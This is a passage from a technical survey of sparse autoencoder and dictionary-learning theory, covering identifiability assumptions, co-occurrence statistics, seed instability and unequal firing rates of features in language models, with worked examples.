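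When two sparse atoms fire independently, at least one of them is active in almost twice as many activations as a single atom is. Any mixture of their rows is therefore denser than either row unless a large share of the entries cancel, which symmetric signs make very unlikely.

The data determine the dictionary uniquely for S up to a constant fraction of d. Finding it efficiently is harder. The ER-SpUD algorithm searches for sparse rows by linear programming and provably works for S up to order √d. A version of it provably fails once S exceeds the order of √(d ln d), even though the data still determine the dictionary. The original analysis requires about d² ln² d activations. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) and *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) reduce this to order d ln d for a slightly modified algorithm.

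### More atoms than dimensions

The argument about rows works only for an invertible dictionary, so it does not apply to superposition, where K > d. Two well-known theorems for that case are about alternating minimisation, which estimates the codes from the current dictionary, uses those codes to improve the dictionary, and repeats.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, estimate the codes by multiplying each activation by the transposed dictionary and setting small entries to zero. This is close to what an SAE's encoder does. If the starting dictionary's atoms are within order 1/ln d of the true ones, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it is of order √(S/d). A refined update removes nearly all of the remaining error, and a separate procedure finds a suitable starting dictionary.

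Their support condition is looser than independence. Each atom must fire at a rate of about S/K and each pair at about S²/K², up to constant factors, and the main steps of the proof use only the upper limit on pairs. Features for Vienna and Austria would still violate it. With K = 100,000 and S = 50, if Vienna fires at the average rate and Austria nearly always fires with it, the pair fires at about 2,000 times the rate S²/K².

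*Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2013) uses ℓ1 minimisation to estimate the codes and least squares to update the dictionary. Its theorem requires a much more accurate starting dictionary, with every atom within 1/(2592S²) of its true value, or about one part in a million for S = 20. But the procedure then converges to the exact dictionary, and the coefficients do not have to average zero.

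| Theorem | Supports | Signs | Magnitudes | Permitted S | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gribonval and Schnass, K = d | Each atom fires independently with probability p | Symmetric and independent | Gaussian | pK on average, with p below 1 − μ₂ | The true dictionary is a local minimum of the ℓ1 norm |
| Spielman and colleagues, K = d | Each atom fires independently with the same probability | Symmetric and independent | Light tails, average not too small | A constant fraction of d for uniqueness, order √d for the algorithm | The factorisation is unique, and an efficient algorithm finds it |
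| Arora and colleagues, K of order d | Rates near S/K for atoms and S²/K² for pairs | Mean zero, pairwise independent given the support | Light tails, all above a fixed minimum | Order 1/(μ ln d), where μ is the coherence | Convergence from a close start, which a separate procedure finds |
| Agarwal and colleagues, K ≥ d | Every set of S atoms equally likely | No condition | Independent draws from one bounded distribution | Order d^(1/6) | Exact convergence from a very close start |

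If all unspecified constants are set to one, the algorithmic guarantees for d = 768 allow at most 28 active atoms for Spielman and colleagues, 3 for Agarwal and colleagues, and 4 for Arora and colleagues if the coherence is as low as 1/√d. SAEs often use more than 28. The actual constants lower these limits further. The theorem by Agarwal and colleagues requires 25,050 · S³/√d to be below 1/2, so even one active atom (S = 1) requires d to be above 2.5 billion. In their experiments, alternating minimisation worked at a much smaller d. With d = 100, K = 200 and S = 3, it reduced the error from 0.56 to about one in a million. But those experiments used coefficients of both signs, so they did not test the positive codes that the theorem allows.

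### What the mean-zero condition does

The role of the mean-zero condition is especially clear in one step of *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013). The algorithm first finds the activations that contain atom a_i with a positive coefficient (or those with a negative one, since an atom's sign is arbitrary), then averages them to estimate a_i.

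Let P(j|i) be the share of these activations in which atom a_j also fires, and let m be the average of the positive coefficients z_i. By linearity, the average activation is

E[x | z_i > 0] = m a_i + Σ_{j≠i} P(j|i) · E[z_j | both fire, z_i > 0] · a_j.

The sum contains the cross terms. The coefficients are independent given the support, so also conditioning on z_i > 0 does not change the distribution of z_j, and the expectation inside the sum is the ordinary mean of an active z_j. That mean is zero by assumption, so only m a_i remains, and rescaling it to length one gives the atom. The average does not depend on P(j|i), so it would be the same even if a_j were present in every one of these activations.

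Now let all active coefficients be positive with mean m. The cross terms survive:

E[x | z_i > 0] = m a_i + m Σ_{j≠i} P(j|i) a_j.

If the atoms fire independently at rate p, the extra term is mp times the sum of the other atoms, which is almost the same vector for every i. This term biases all the estimated atoms in nearly the same direction, and more data does not remove the bias. For 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions with S = 20, the bias is 0.31 times as long as the atom's own contribution, so the estimate has a cosine of about 0.95 with the true atom. If the atoms had an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, the bias would be six times as long as that contribution.

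This bias is easy to remove. The average over all activations is mp Σ_j a_j, and subtracting it leaves exactly m(1 − p)a_i. An SAE's decoder has a constant term that can play this role. If the atoms do not fire independently, however, subtracting the overall average leaves

m(1 − p_i)a_i + m Σ_{j≠i} (P(j|i) − p_j) a_j,

where p_j is the overall firing rate of atom a_j. Every atom that accompanies a_i more often than its overall rate predicts now contaminates the estimate. For Vienna, P(j|i) for Austria is close to 1, so the estimated direction lies about halfway between the two. Random signs would have prevented this despite the dependent supports. Once the signs are all positive, the method relies on independent firing.

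The same cross terms appear in second moments. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that with uniformly random supports and a non-zero mean m, every pair of different coefficients has

E[z_i z_j] = S(S − 1)m² / (K(K − 1)).

Since this is the same for all pairs, it stretches the data along one direction, the sum of all atoms. If every active coefficient equals 1 in the 4,096-atom example, the mean square along that direction is nearly five times that along a typical other direction. Their proof still works because the stretching barely affects the smallest eigenvalue of the coefficients' second-moment matrix, so the least-squares step remains solvable. The largest eigenvalue can grow from S/K to about S²/K, and the error bounds have to allow for that.

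### Assumptions that are only convenient

When an assumption fails, the data may still determine the dictionary, even if a proof no longer applies or an algorithm performs worse. The failure is much more serious if a second dictionary fits the data equally well, because then no algorithm can identify the true one.

Positive coefficients alone do not allow a second dictionary to fit the data. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem covers them. Spielman and colleagues' uniqueness proof uses symmetric signs only to prevent large-scale cancellation, which positive coefficients drawn independently from a continuous distribution would also prevent. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) assume non-negative codes and prove a recovery theorem for a method of training SAEs. They argue that the opposite of a feature's direction would often represent a different or even contradictory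 concept.

Arora, Ge and Moitra prove a second theorem without the mean-zero condition, but it permits S only up to about d^(1/4) instead of nearly √d and no longer guarantees that the error falls to zero with more data. The limit on S is lower because their test of whether two activations share an atom uses the inner product of the activations. If the supports are disjoint, this inner product is a sum of S² small terms. Random signs make most of the terms cancel, so the sum grows like S, but without random signs it could grow like S². They also observed that K-SVD, a popular dictionary learning algorithm, performs worse when the coefficients do not average zero.

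The minimum magnitude in the theorem of Arora and colleagues is also a convenience. Their encoder applies a fixed threshold, so active coefficients must stand out from the interference. The uniqueness theorem holds for the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, which has no such minimum. Unequal firing rates mainly affect how much data is needed, because rare atoms appear in fewer samples.

### Two atoms that always fire together

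Some separate firing is indispensable. Suppose that a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1) always fire together and always with equal coefficients z. Their joint contribution to an activation is z(1, 1). At least two other explanations fit every activation exactly:

| Atoms | Coefficients | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | z and z | 2z |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.894, 0.447) | z and 0.447z | 1.447z |
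| (0.707, 0.707) alone | 1.414z | 1.414z |

The second dictionary is as sparse as the true one, and the third is sparser. More data cannot help, because every new activation contains the same combination. A method that favors sparser codes will choose the merged atom and never find a₁ or a₂. The uniqueness argument fails because the two atoms' rows in Z are non-zero in the same activations, so mixing them does not produce a denser row. The identifiability result in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* excludes this case by assumption.

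Random signs do not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the two atoms still fire in exactly the same activations, but their coefficients are independent Gaussians. If we rotate both atoms by the same angle in their plane, the new coefficients are again independent Gaussians, with the same variance and in the same activations. The original and rotated dictionaries therefore produce identical statistics, even though every sign is fair and independent. The atoms in the Bernoulli-Gaussian model can be identified because they fire independently of each other.

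Two atoms that rarely fire separately can still be identified, because activations that contain only one of them reveal its direction. Recovering them by minimising the ℓ1 norm may require much more separate firing. In the earlier two-atom calculation, let s be the share of a₁'s activations in which a₂ is absent, and suppose that the size of z₁ does not depend on whether a₂ is present. With random signs, the true a₁ gives a lower average ℓ1 norm than slightly tilted versions if |c| < s. With positive coefficients, the condition is 1 − 2s < c < 1. If a₂ accompanies a₁ 90% of the time, perpendicular atoms meet the condition for random signs, but with positive coefficients the cosine c has to exceed 0.8. Below 0.8, tilting a₁ towards a₂ lowers the norm more on the 90% of activations that contain both than it raises it on the other 10%.

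Where a₁ fires alone, the tilted dictionary needs a negative amount of a₂ to reproduce the activation, which a ReLU SAE cannot supply. Requiring non-negative codes therefore restores some of the protection that random signs provided. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition for non-negative codes that trade reconstruction error against an ℓ1 penalty, without assuming any random model. This condition depends on the range of values that the other features take while one feature is off, not on how often they take them. A few activations that contain one feature without the other can therefore be enough to keep two highly correlated features separate. Features that are never off at the same time can merge if their directions are closely aligned.

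## How can the assumptions be tested when the true features are unknown?

Whether two features ever fire separately depends on the true code z, but for a trained language model researchers have only an SAE's estimate ẑ. Counting how often two latents fire together is informative about the language model only if the latents track its features. SAE training also affects these counts in ways unrelated to the text.

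### How training shapes the latents' statistics

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU and TopK encoders both restrict codes to non-negative values, so finding only positive coefficients is no evidence against the random-sign assumption. If a feature did take both signs, a sparse autoencoder could represent it with two latents pointing in opposite directions. Those latents would never fire together, so a feature with perfectly random signs would appear to violate independent firing.

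A TopK SAE has exactly k active latents on every token, so the number of active latents stays fixed even if the number of active features varies. The fixed number also prevents the latents from firing fully independently, because the covariances between latent i and all the other latents must add up to −p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is latent i's firing rate. With thousands of latents, the average covariance between two latents is tiny, but latents that fire together unusually often must fire less often with others to compensate.

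The sparsity objective can hide the strongest dependence between features. If two features that always fire together merge into one latent, as in the earlier two-atom example, there is no pair of latents whose joint firings can be counted. Absorption, where a general latent does not fire on cases where a more specific latent fires instead, can also hide dependence. Suppose that in a million tokens the feature for Austria fires 1,000 times, and the feature for Vienna fires on 200 of those tokens and nowhere else. If the two features were independent, we would expect 0.2 joint firings, but there are 200. If the Vienna latent fully absorbs the Austria latent on those tokens, the Austria latent fires 800 times and the two latents never fire together. We would now expect 0.16 joint firings under independence, so the observed count of zero is consistent with independence even though the Vienna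 feature never fires without the Austria feature.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler influence, crediting the argument to Lubana and colleagues. If the noise is Gaussian, minimising the SAE's loss is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under a prior proportional to exp(−λ Σ|z_i|). The sum runs over all tokens, so the prior treats their codes as independent, and shuffling the tokens does not change the loss. The L1 penalty also sums over latents, so the prior treats them as independent too. The data can override this prior, so estimated codes can still be strongly dependent. But if two codes fit an activation equally well, the loss does not favour the one that makes sense given the surrounding text.

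### Measuring co-occurrence

Suppose that latents i and j fire on shares p_i and p_j of N tokens, and both fire on a share p_ij. If they fire independently, the expected number of joint firings is

N p_i p_j.

Two common statistics measure how far the data depart from this. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables:

φ = (p_ij − p_i p_j) / √(p_i(1 − p_i) p_j(1 − p_j))

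Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) compares the observed and expected rates on a logarithmic scale:

NPMI = ln(p_ij / (p_i p_j)) / (−ln p_ij)

It is 1 if the latents always fire together, 0 if they fire independently, and −1 in the limit where they never fire together.

Suppose two latents each fire on 1 in 1,000 tokens in a sample of a million. If they fired independently, we would expect one joint firing, and the chance of 200 or more would be about 1 in 10³⁷⁵. Yet with 200 joint firings, φ is only 0.20, because 80% of each latent's firings occur without the other. NPMI is 0.62.

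The first row of this table is that example, and the other two show how the statistics can mislead:

| Firings of each latent in a million tokens | Joint firings | Expected | φ | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 100 and 100 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the rarer latent fires only when the common one does, yet both statistics are lower than in the first row. This one-way dependence is clear from the share of each latent's firings in which the other also fires, which is 100% for the rarer latent. In the third row, the two latents fire together only twice, but their NPMI is higher than in the second row.

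The ratio of observed to expected joint firings is the most useful number for comparison with the theorems. For instance, Arora and colleagues' condition on pairs allows joint firing rates within a constant factor of S²/K². A 200-fold excess would matter for this condition, but a 1% excess would not, even though a billion tokens could make it statistically significant.

Another advantage of the ratio is that random misses do not change it. Suppose each latent in the first row misses half of its feature's occurrences, independently of everything else. The joint count falls to 50 and the expected count to 0.25, so the ratio is still 200, while φ halves to 0.10. But if a latent's misses depend on which other features are present, as with absorption, the ratio changes too.

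### Billions of pairs

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated NPMI for all of the about 2.1 billion pairs of latents in a 65,536-latent SAE trained on Llama 3.3 70B. Even if every pair were independent, a test at the usual 5% level could flag around 100 million of them as dependent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of about 2 in 100 billion. A strong positive association is still easy to detect, since 14 joint firings are enough when one is expected. Mutual exclusion is much harder to detect, because there is a 37% chance of seeing no joint firings when one is expected. Zero joint firings pass the corrected threshold only if about 25 are expected, which requires 25 million tokens for latents that each fire on 1 token in 1,000.

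Rare latents can produce misleading results even without a formal test. If 65,536 latents each fired independently on 100 of a million tokens, more than 100,000 pairs would fire together at least twice by chance. A list of pairs ranked by NPMI would be full of these chance pairs unless the researcher also required a minimum number of joint firings.

These calculations also treat tokens as independent draws, but one long article about Vienna could supply all 200 joint firings in the worked example. It is better to resample whole documents and recompute the statistic each time, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) does when comparing SAEs. In a synthetic test, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true values 94.5% to 95.5% of the time. Coverage fell substantially when a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimates, which is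 likely to happen with rare features.

To test their method, Jiang and colleagues added 10 texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones, and recovered the planted pairs. For real data, they had a language model judge whether each concept was present and recalculated NPMI from those judgments. Pairs that the SAE had found generally scored higher than pairs from two other methods. The associations are therefore often real, but they count a latent as present if it fires anywhere in a document, whereas the random-support assumption is about features that are active on the same token.

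### SAEs with different seeds find different latents

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered the true features, changing the seed should change only the order of the latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise their average similarity. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner whether they matched by encoder or decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

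Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, reporting an average cosine of 0.80 between paired latents in TopK SAEs they trained on Pythia-160M. This contradicts the previous result less than it seems to, because many latents can still fall below a cutoff of 0.7 when the average is 0.80. They also used half as many latents, a different part of the model, and training settings chosen to maximise agreement. Agreement depended strongly on firing rate, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent.

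The largest of these studies, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced this unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were much more stable, with 81% of latents reappearing almost always, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

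A co-occurrence statistic from one SAE may therefore describe latents that would not appear in an SAE trained with another seed. Using only stable latents helps, but it biases the sample towards features that fire often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Error bars that reflect only the choice of documents are also too narrow. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared how much SAEs disagree on two topics, the choice of seeds contributed a standard error of 0.0038, compared with 0.0018 from the choice of documents.

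Matching latents by direction only partly solves the problem, because co-occurrence statistics require the firing patterns to match. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly, two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and identical firing patterns.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from SAEs trained with different seeds span similar subspaces, even though the individual directions differ. They reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 atoms pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a common plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Within such a plane, which latents fire together depends on the directions that a particular SAE happened to learn,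 so counts of how often pairs fire together provide little evidence about the features.

Agreement between seeds does not reliably show whether SAEs have found the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data from 80 known atoms. The best-matching latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true atoms, but SAEs from different seeds matched each other at only 0.77, because they used their spare latents differently. SAEs can also agree without having found the true features. If the sparsity objective favours merging two features, every seed may produce the same merged latent.

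### Why an encoder can misread the support

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE can get the support wrong, because its encoder makes a single pass instead of solving an optimisation problem for each activation. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap, because the encoder relies on computation done during training.

A dictionary with five atoms in four dimensions shows how the gap arises. Let a₁ to a₄ be perpendicular, and let

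b = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/2.

If only one atom is active at a time, with any positive coefficient, basis pursuit always identifies it. For example, the true code for b has a total absolute value of 1, while the alternative that uses the other four atoms has a total of 2.

A ReLU latent for b fires when w · x + β is positive, where w contains its encoder weights and β is its bias. It should be zero on every positive multiple of a₁, which requires β ≤ 0 and w · a₁ ≤ 0. The same holds for a₂, a₃ and a₄. Since b is half the sum of these four atoms, w · b ≤ 0 as well, so a latent that meets these requirements can't fire on b, however it is trained.

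A TopK encoder can handle this case because it compares the latents' scores, but it can fail when two atoms are active. Let x = a₁ + 0.8a₂, and let the encoder score each atom by its inner product with x. The scores are 1 for a₁, 0.8 for a₂ and 0.9 for an inactive atom b, so with k = 2 the encoder selects a₁ and b. If such activations are common, the latents for a₁ and b will often fire together, even if the features never do. The atoms here overlap far more than typical pairs in a large dictionary, but many small overlaps can cause the same kind of error.

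O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-pass encoder, which applies a linear map and then a nonlinearity, cannot recover every sparse code when there are more atoms (K) than dimensions (d) and two or more atoms can be active at once. This holds even where compressed sensing can recover the codes, because the encoder's scores before the nonlinearity vary in at most d dimensions, while the codes vary in K. They also tested encoders on synthetic data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. With the true dictionary fixed, a deeper encoder's codes correlated with the true ones nearly 10% better than the SAE encoder's did, and optimising each code separately worked best.

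For real SAEs, however, the dictionary may be a bigger problem than the encoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data with non-negative coefficients and tested the methods on combinations of features that were absent from training. Solving for each code separately with the true dictionary worked almost perfectly. Doing so with an SAE's learned dictionary was not meaningfully better than using the SAE's encoder, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

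They also found that the encoder adapts to the combinations in its training data and does worse on new ones. This is a particular problem for measuring dependence, because the encoder is most likely to make errors on the rare cases in which one feature appears without its usual companion, and those cases show that the two features are separate.

### Substitutes for the true features

Researchers can approximate the true features by labelling features themselves. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. To find the direction for "the next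 name is Mary", they averaged the activations for all sentences with that attribute and subtracted the average for all sentences.

Dependent features distorted this same averaging step in the dictionary learning proof. Here the researcher writes the sentences and can avoid the problem by varying the attributes independently. The reconstructions from these directions were sufficient and necessary for the task, and changing one attribute's direction gave precise control over the model's behaviour. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions.

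With the labels, a researcher can also measure how often a latent fires without its attribute, and how often it fails to fire when the attribute is present. The researcher could then check whether these misses depend on other features, which would distort the co-occurrence ratio. But the labelled sentences can't be used to measure how often features fire together in ordinary text, because the researcher decides which attributes occur. They also can't be used to test signs or magnitudes, because each attribute value has a fixed contribution. The method requires separate work for every task, and Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of attributes was crucial.

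Another control is to train SAEs on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatically generated explanations of the latents could still score highly. This control is also useful for co-occurrence, because even a random model's activations depend on the words in the input. Latents that respond to particular words will fire together if those words appear together. A statistic that is the same for the random and trained models is therefore not evidence of what the trained model has learned.

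Text statistics don't require an SAE, so they contain no encoder errors. Song and colleagues counted tokens in a sample of a million from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found a Zipfian distribution, with a few very common tokens and many rare ones. But words don't match features one-to-one. The word "bank" can correspond to several features, and a feature for Austria may be active throughout an article that rarely mentions the country. Text statistics can therefore show that the input violates an assumption, but not that a given layer's features do.

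With synthetic data, the researcher knows every feature and can measure exactly how an SAE distorts the statistics, but the results carry over to language models only if the synthetic features resemble real ones. Benchmarks such as SynthSAEBench build in more realistic dependence between features, and bag-of-words superposition takes its co-occurrences from real text.

An experiment by Song and colleagues shows how large the distortion can be. They divided 800 features into 10 equal groups, made some groups much more common than others, and trained an SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents per group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common as another received about 2.6 times as many latents, although both contained the same number of features. Anyone who used the latents to infer how the features were distributed would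 have wrongly concluded that common groups had many more features than rare ones.

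## Do features fire equally often and with similar strength?

The simplest version of the random-support assumption gives every atom the same firing rate, S/K. To check this, researchers can run an SAE on a sample of text, count the tokens on which each latent fires, and plot the counts from highest to lowest. If all rates were equal, the curve would be nearly flat.

### Measured firing rates

Measured firing rates fall steeply from the most frequent latents to the least frequent. Researchers usually describe this decline with a Zipf law, in which the i-th most frequent latent fires at a rate proportional to 1/i^α. If α is 1, the 1,000th latent fires a tenth as often as the 100th.

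Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a Zipf law to the firing rates of latents in a set of open-source SAEs. The R² was 0.982 overall and 0.996 for the latents ranked 100 to 20,000. The rarest latents fired less often than the law predicts. For activations of GPT-2's width, 768, the fitted rates were roughly proportional to 1/(i + 6.8), where i is the latent's rank.

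In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents on Gemma-2-2b and counted firings on 100,000 new tokens. The exponents ranged from 1.00 to 1.20, with R² between 0.868 and 0.887, and the rarest latents again fired less often than the fitted line predicts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found flatter curves for two SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. Between the 100th and 10,000th most frequent latents, the exponent was 0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.57 for one with 32,000. With an exponent of 0.57, the 1,000th latent fires 27% as often as the 100th.

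A high R² is weak evidence for a power law in particular, because any sorted curve falls steadily and other skewed distributions might fit about as well. Equal rates are still easy to rule out. In Peter and Søgaard's SAEs, the average latent fires on 1 token in 256, or about 390 times in 100,000 tokens. If every latent fired at that rate, chance would spread the counts only from about 300 to 480. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs with 32,768 latents, 50 of which are active per token. With equal rates, each latent would fire about 150 times in 100,000 tokens, and practically none would stay silent. But He, Shu and colleagues consider it satisfactory if about 10% never fire in a sample of that size.

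Under Ayonrinde's fit, the most frequent atom in the running example (K = 4,096 atoms, S = 20) fires on 40% of tokens and the rarest on 1 in 1,300, a ratio of more than 500. The 100 most frequent atoms produce 42% of all firings, and only about one atom in six fires more often than the average of 0.49% of tokens.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and found that, in a typical one, 0.02% to 0.04% of latents fired on more than 90% of inputs. The highest share was 10.18%, in an SAE trained on a Pythia model.

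### What the SAE adds to the inequality

The type of SAE and its training targets affect these numbers. For the Pythia SAEs from one benchmark suite, Zhang and Wang report that the most frequent latent fired on a median of 78% of inputs in TopK SAEs and 98% in ReLU SAEs. The language models were the same, so at least part of the difference comes from the SAEs. He et al. aim to have fewer than 2% of latents fire on more than a tenth of tokens, so firing rates in SAEs tuned this way partly reflect that target.

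An off-centre cloud of activations can also create very frequent and silent latents. If μ is the average activation, an encoder with weights w computes

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The first term is the same for every token. If it is large and positive, the latent always fires, and if it is large and negative, the latent never does. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the offset by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. With 100,000 samples, they calculate that the share of latents that the ReLU silences at the start of training is

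Φ(−4.26/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. For AlphaFold3, a protein model with γ near 15, this is 39%. For GPT-2, γ is below 1 and the share is at most about 1 in 100,000. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without any silent latents on every language model they tried, and subtracting μ beforehand removed the problem elsewhere. This mechanism therefore probably explains little of the inequality in language models.

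Other distortions make the curve flatter than the true one. Michaud and colleagues point out that an SAE may cover a single multi-dimensional feature with many latents. If a feature fires on 10% of tokens and 20 latents divide those tokens evenly, the SAE shows 20 latents with rates of 0.5% and none with 10%. Their experiments suggest that this effect is limited, since SAEs used only about two latents per dimension when the strength of an artificial feature varied, as it plausibly does in language models. Absorption also lowers the rates of general latents, and the rarest features may have no latent.

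The true exponent is therefore unknown, but features clearly fire at unequal rates. Song and colleagues' token counts show the same pattern in raw text, without an SAE.

Learning also takes more activations when the rates are unequal. In the running example, every atom would probably have fired at least once after about 1,700 activations if the rates were equal, but with the Zipf rates this takes about 8,000.

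### Random supports with unequal rates

The theory does not require features to fire equally often. Ruetz and Schnass use two models of the support in which each atom i has its own probability p_i, and these probabilities sum to S.

In Poisson sampling, each atom i is active independently with probability p_i. The number of active atoms averages S but varies from one activation to the next. Rejective sampling draws atoms the same way but keeps only the draws with exactly S active atoms. Some p_i can equal 1, so the models can include a feature that is active on every token, such as English text.

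Their main result is about how well conditioned the active atoms are. Let H = DᵀD − Id, which contains the cosines between different atoms and has zeros on the diagonal. Let W = diag(√p) be the diagonal matrix of the square roots of the probabilities. Define

B² = max over j of Σ_{i≠j} p_i (a_i · a_j)²,

which is the largest squared row length of HW. Under Poisson sampling, the sum is the expected total squared overlap between a_j and the other active atoms. Then for every r ≥ 2e²‖WHW‖,

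P(‖D_Iᵀ D_I − Id‖ ≥ r) ≤ 216K · exp(−min{r²/(4e²B²), r/(2μ)}),

where μ is now the coherence again and e is 2.718.

In their proof, Ruetz and Schnass first replace rejective sampling with Poisson sampling. Adding an atom to a support cannot improve its conditioning, and Poisson sampling produces at least S active atoms in at least half of its draws. The failure probability under rejective sampling is therefore at most twice that under Poisson sampling. Because Poisson sampling includes each atom independently of the others, they can then apply a concentration inequality for sums of independent random matrices.

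### Frequent atoms must overlap less

B² weights each squared cosine by p_i, so overlap with a frequent atom increases B² more than the same overlap with a rare one. An atom that fires 100 times as often must have cosines one-tenth as large to make the same contribution. In WHW, the cosine between atoms i and j has the weight √(p_i p_j), so the condition on WHW restricts overlap between two frequent atoms the most.

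If the atoms point in random directions, independently of their rates, the average squared cosine is 1/d and the expected overlap is S/d, whatever the rates are. In the running example, the expected overlap is 0.026 for both equal and Zipf rates, although the overlap varies more from atom to atom with Zipf rates. Unequal rates are harmful mainly when the frequent atoms are also the ones that overlap.

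Zhang and Wang's survey gives some reason to worry that frequent features overlap. They sorted latents into four groups by their average share of the total activation on an input. The most dominant group accounted for 52% to 86% of the pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, depending on the type of SAE. If one atom in such a pair fires on 5% of tokens, it adds at least 0.05 × 0.7², or about 0.025, to the other atom's overlap. That is roughly as much as all the other atoms together add in the random dictionary. However, near-duplicate latents may be copies of one feature, so they do not prove that the model's own frequent features overlap this much.

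Ruetz and Schnass also derive a guarantee for basis pursuit with random signs. Its constants are too large for it to apply to a small language model, as with equal rates. In the running example, a failure probability of 1% would require a coherence below 0.014, but no dictionary of this shape can have a coherence below 0.033.

The weighted quantities are still useful for predicting performance. Ruetz and Schnass compared two ways of taking 512 measurements of patches of a photograph, whose wavelet coefficients have very unequal rates. One had a coherence of 0.89 and B = 3.80, and the other had a slightly worse coherence of 0.98 but B = 0.84. Basis pursuit had a mean squared error of 0.18 with the first and 0.06 with the second, so choosing between them by coherence would have given the larger error.

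Methods that select atoms by inner product can use the rates to improve their selection. Ruetz and Schnass show that they do better if they compare the activation with suitably rescaled columns of (DPDᵀ)⁻¹D, where P = diag(p). This reduces the influence of directions crowded with frequent atoms. An SAE's encoder weights can differ from its decoder weights, so training could in principle find a similar correction.

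None of this relaxes the independence assumption. Under Poisson sampling, atoms i and j fire together at exactly the rate p_i p_j. Fixing the number of active atoms at S makes joint firing slightly less likely. It also changes the individual rates, but *Bounds for matrices of inclusion probabilities in rejective sampling* (Ruetz and Schnass, 2022) proves that atom i's observed rate stays between (1 − max p)p_i and 2p_i. So no choice of p_i can make the Vienna and Austria features fire together 200 times as often as their separate rates predict.

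### Recovery with unequal rates in synthetic data

The conditioning theorem applies to a known dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether unequal firing rates prevent an algorithm from learning an unknown one. They generated activations in 768 dimensions from random atoms, with about 60 active at a time and only positive coefficients. They varied the number of atoms from 3,072 to 12,288 and the Zipf exponent from 0 (equal rates) to 1, which gave 16 settings. The atoms fired independently in every setting. Each SAE trained for five passes over a million activations.

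The table gives the average cosine between the true atoms and the matched SAE atoms:

| Zipf exponent | SAE | 3,072 atoms | 6,144 atoms | 9,216 atoms | 12,288 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
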